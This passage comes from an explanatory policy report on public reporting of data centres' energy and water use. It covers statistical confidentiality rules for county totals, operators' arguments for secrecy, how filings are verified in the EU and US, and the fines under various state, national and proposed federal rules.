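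A group of three also gives little protection if one site is very small. If a third site in the county used 2,000 megawatt-hours, the total would be 217,496 megawatt-hours. The operator of the invented data centre could subtract its own 68,328 and get 149,168, only 1.4% more than the colocation site used.

Many agencies therefore also check whether one or two members dominate the group. Under the "p per cent rule", an agency withholds a total if the second-largest member could use it to estimate the largest member's figure to within a chosen percentage. At a threshold of 10%, the agency would withhold this county's total, because the estimate is off by only 1.4%.

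Withholding one county's total may not be enough to keep it confidential. If the agency published the state's total and the totals of every other county, anyone could calculate the missing one by subtraction. The agency would have to withhold a second county's total, even if that county had dozens of sites and no confidentiality problem of its own.

Under these rules, EIA would withhold the most information where residents have the most at stake. A rural county with one very large data centre would get no figure, or only a figure for a region too large for its council to use, while a suburb with 30 medium-sized sites could get its total. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, and the United States has more than 3,100 counties, so EIA could rarely publish a county figure from the survey outside a few clusters such as Northern Virginia.

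Utility data might reveal more. EIA already publishes each utility's electricity sales by customer type from Form EIA-861. If it added data centres as a customer type and published the results the same way, the figure for a rural electric cooperative with a single data centre would show how much electricity that site bought. EIA would have to decide whether to withhold such figures.

### The arguments for secrecy

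Operators and their trade groups argue that site figures should be kept secret mainly to protect trade secrets, tenants' privacy and physical security. Each reason justifies keeping some of the information in a filing confidential, but not all of it.

**Trade secrets.** A site's capacity is rarely secret. The Harvard-led researchers bought capacity figures for nearly all of their 403 sites from a commercial vendor and used satellite images to check the buildings. In many places, air-quality permits also list a site's backup generators. If a permit for the invented data centre listed six 3-megawatt generators, one of them a spare, a competitor could infer that the site needs at most about 15 megawatts, but could not tell that it draws 7.8 megawatts on average. The utility knows the site's actual consumption but does not normally publish it.

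An energy report would add information about how heavily the site is used, which could help a competitor. An operator known to have half-empty halls would be in a weaker position to negotiate rent, and a jump in an AI developer's electricity use could hint at a new model. But this information soon becomes outdated. If an authority published figures for 2026 in August 2027, they would describe electricity used between seven and 20 months earlier. Waiting another year would remove most of their remaining commercial value.

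Other industries already accept this kind of disclosure. The EU publishes the annual emissions of individual power plants and steelworks in its emissions trading system, even though competitors can use them to estimate output. In Oregon, the city of The Dalles sued a newspaper in 2021 to withhold the water use of Google's data centres as a trade secret. (AI Now names Google as the plaintiff.) The city gave up the case in 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google has since begun to publish water use for individual sites.

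AI Now wants states to rule out trade secret claims for energy and water data. That would be simpler than Irion's case-by-case approach, which could require separate decisions for more than 2,000 European sites. A reasonable compromise is for legislators to list a few figures that are always public, such as total energy, water and PUE, and let operators claim protection for the rest.

The argument about tenants' data is weak for most colocation buildings. The total for a building with 20 tenants reveals little about any one of them, and an energy figure doesn't show what data they store. The argument is stronger for a building with one or two tenants. If there are two and each knows its own consumption, either could estimate the other's by subtracting its own from the total, as the two operators could in the county example.

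Publishing a data centre's total energy use would hardly help an attacker, who can already find most large sites on a map. But European filings also describe how much spare power and cooling equipment each site has, and those details could help an attacker plan how to shut it down. An authority could keep those entries secret and still publish the site's energy and water use.

### Who checks the figures

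EU law does not require an outside audit of operators' filings. National authorities can check them, but the Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, according to Schmidt and Joyner.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the March 2026 draft of the rating scheme, includes automatic checks. If the operator of the invented site typed an extra zero in its total energy, the checks would catch the error because the PUE would come out at 12.6. They would probably not catch an operator measuring IT energy at the UPS input instead of the output, because the resulting PUE of 1.20 looks plausible. That error would earn the site a B instead of a C on the label's scale.

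An inspector could find such errors using documents the operator already has. Utility bills and generator records confirm the total energy, and the operator's record of its metering points shows where it measured IT energy. In a colocation building, the inspector could also check the operator's invoices to tenants, which often include charges for the electricity the tenants' machines use. If the reported IT energy was several per cent higher than the invoiced total, the inspector could ask why.

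Comparing two independent reports is another good way to check the data, but the Commission is moving away from it. It wants the database to become one of the main sources for the EU's official energy statistics, so that operators don't have to report the same data twice. Statisticians would then have one fewer set of figures to compare.

EIA could check American filings against earlier years and utilities' sales. It could ask an operator to correct a suspicious answer, but confidentiality law would stop it from passing that answer to a regulator for enforcement. S. 4213, a Senate bill, would give the job to state agencies, or to federal ones where a state doesn't collect the data. According to Congress.wiki, the federal agencies could charge data centres fees to pay for this work. Such fees could also pay for spot checks of meters and bills.

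### Fines

The fines for not reporting, or for reporting badly, differ far more than the reports themselves.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Texas water survey | In force | Up to $500 |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | In force, may be cut back | Up to €100,000 |
| Pennsylvania's HB 1924 | Enacted | $10,000 a day |
| S. 4213 | Bill, introduced 25 March 2026 | $20,000 a day for negligent reporting |
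| H.R. 10950 | Bill, introduced 29 October 2026 | Up to $1 million a day |

A report filed 30 days late would bring a penalty of $300,000 at Pennsylvania's rate, $600,000 under the Senate bill and up to $30 million under the House bill. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

A flat daily fine is a much heavier burden on small sites than on large ones. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the invented data centre spends about $15,000 a day on electricity, so a fine of $10,000 a day would equal two-thirds of its power bill. A campus that drew a constant gigawatt would spend $1.92 million a day, and the same fine would equal about 0.5% of that. The House bill's maximum fine would be about half of the campus's daily power bill but 67 times the invented site's. A fine for each megawatt of capacity would be fairer.

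Even a moderate fine can deter late filing if authorities sometimes impose it. If only one in 100 operators that filed 30 days late had to pay Pennsylvania's $300,000 fine, the expected cost of filing late would be $3,000, several times the approximately $827 that EIA expects its form to cost an operator. At the same odds, the Texas water survey's maximum fine of $500 would make the expected cost $5.

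The bills also differ in what they punish. The Senate bill would fine operators for negligent reporting, so it would probably spare one that took reasonable care but still made a mistake. H.R. 10950 would also punish incomplete reports, according to Edwards. A colocation operator could then be fined because its tenants refused to provide their data. EUDCA suggests that European governments could shield colocation operators from liability in such cases. That would be fair, but the data would still be missing unless the tenants became liable instead.

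In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties for not reporting. The duty to report applies in all of them, but in June 2024 EUDCA concluded that a country that had not yet written the directive into national law probably had no penalty in place. Most countries were in that position in 2024, according to Inside Energy & Environment. The Commission can take such a government to court, but it can't fine operators itself.

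Nearly two-thirds of eligible sites were missing from the database in April 2026, so European governments have probably not enforced the duty widely. In the United States, the federal fines exist only in bills, and California's reporting law has not yet taken effect. In Texas, the attorney general has begun to enforce the state's water survey law by investigating data centres that did not respond.

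Authorities also have options other than fines. AI Now suggests that local governments reserve the right to revoke a site's permit or certificate of occupancy if it breaks transparency conditions, but warns that they may need to check whether this is legal. The threat would be most credible before a site opened, as with grid connections in Texas.

A cheaper option is to publish the names of sites that have not filed. This should not breach the EU's secrecy clause, which covers what operators send to the database, but the authority would first need a reliable list of the sites that must report. The new labels could have a similar effect from August 2027, because customers who find no label for a large data centre could ask its operator why.
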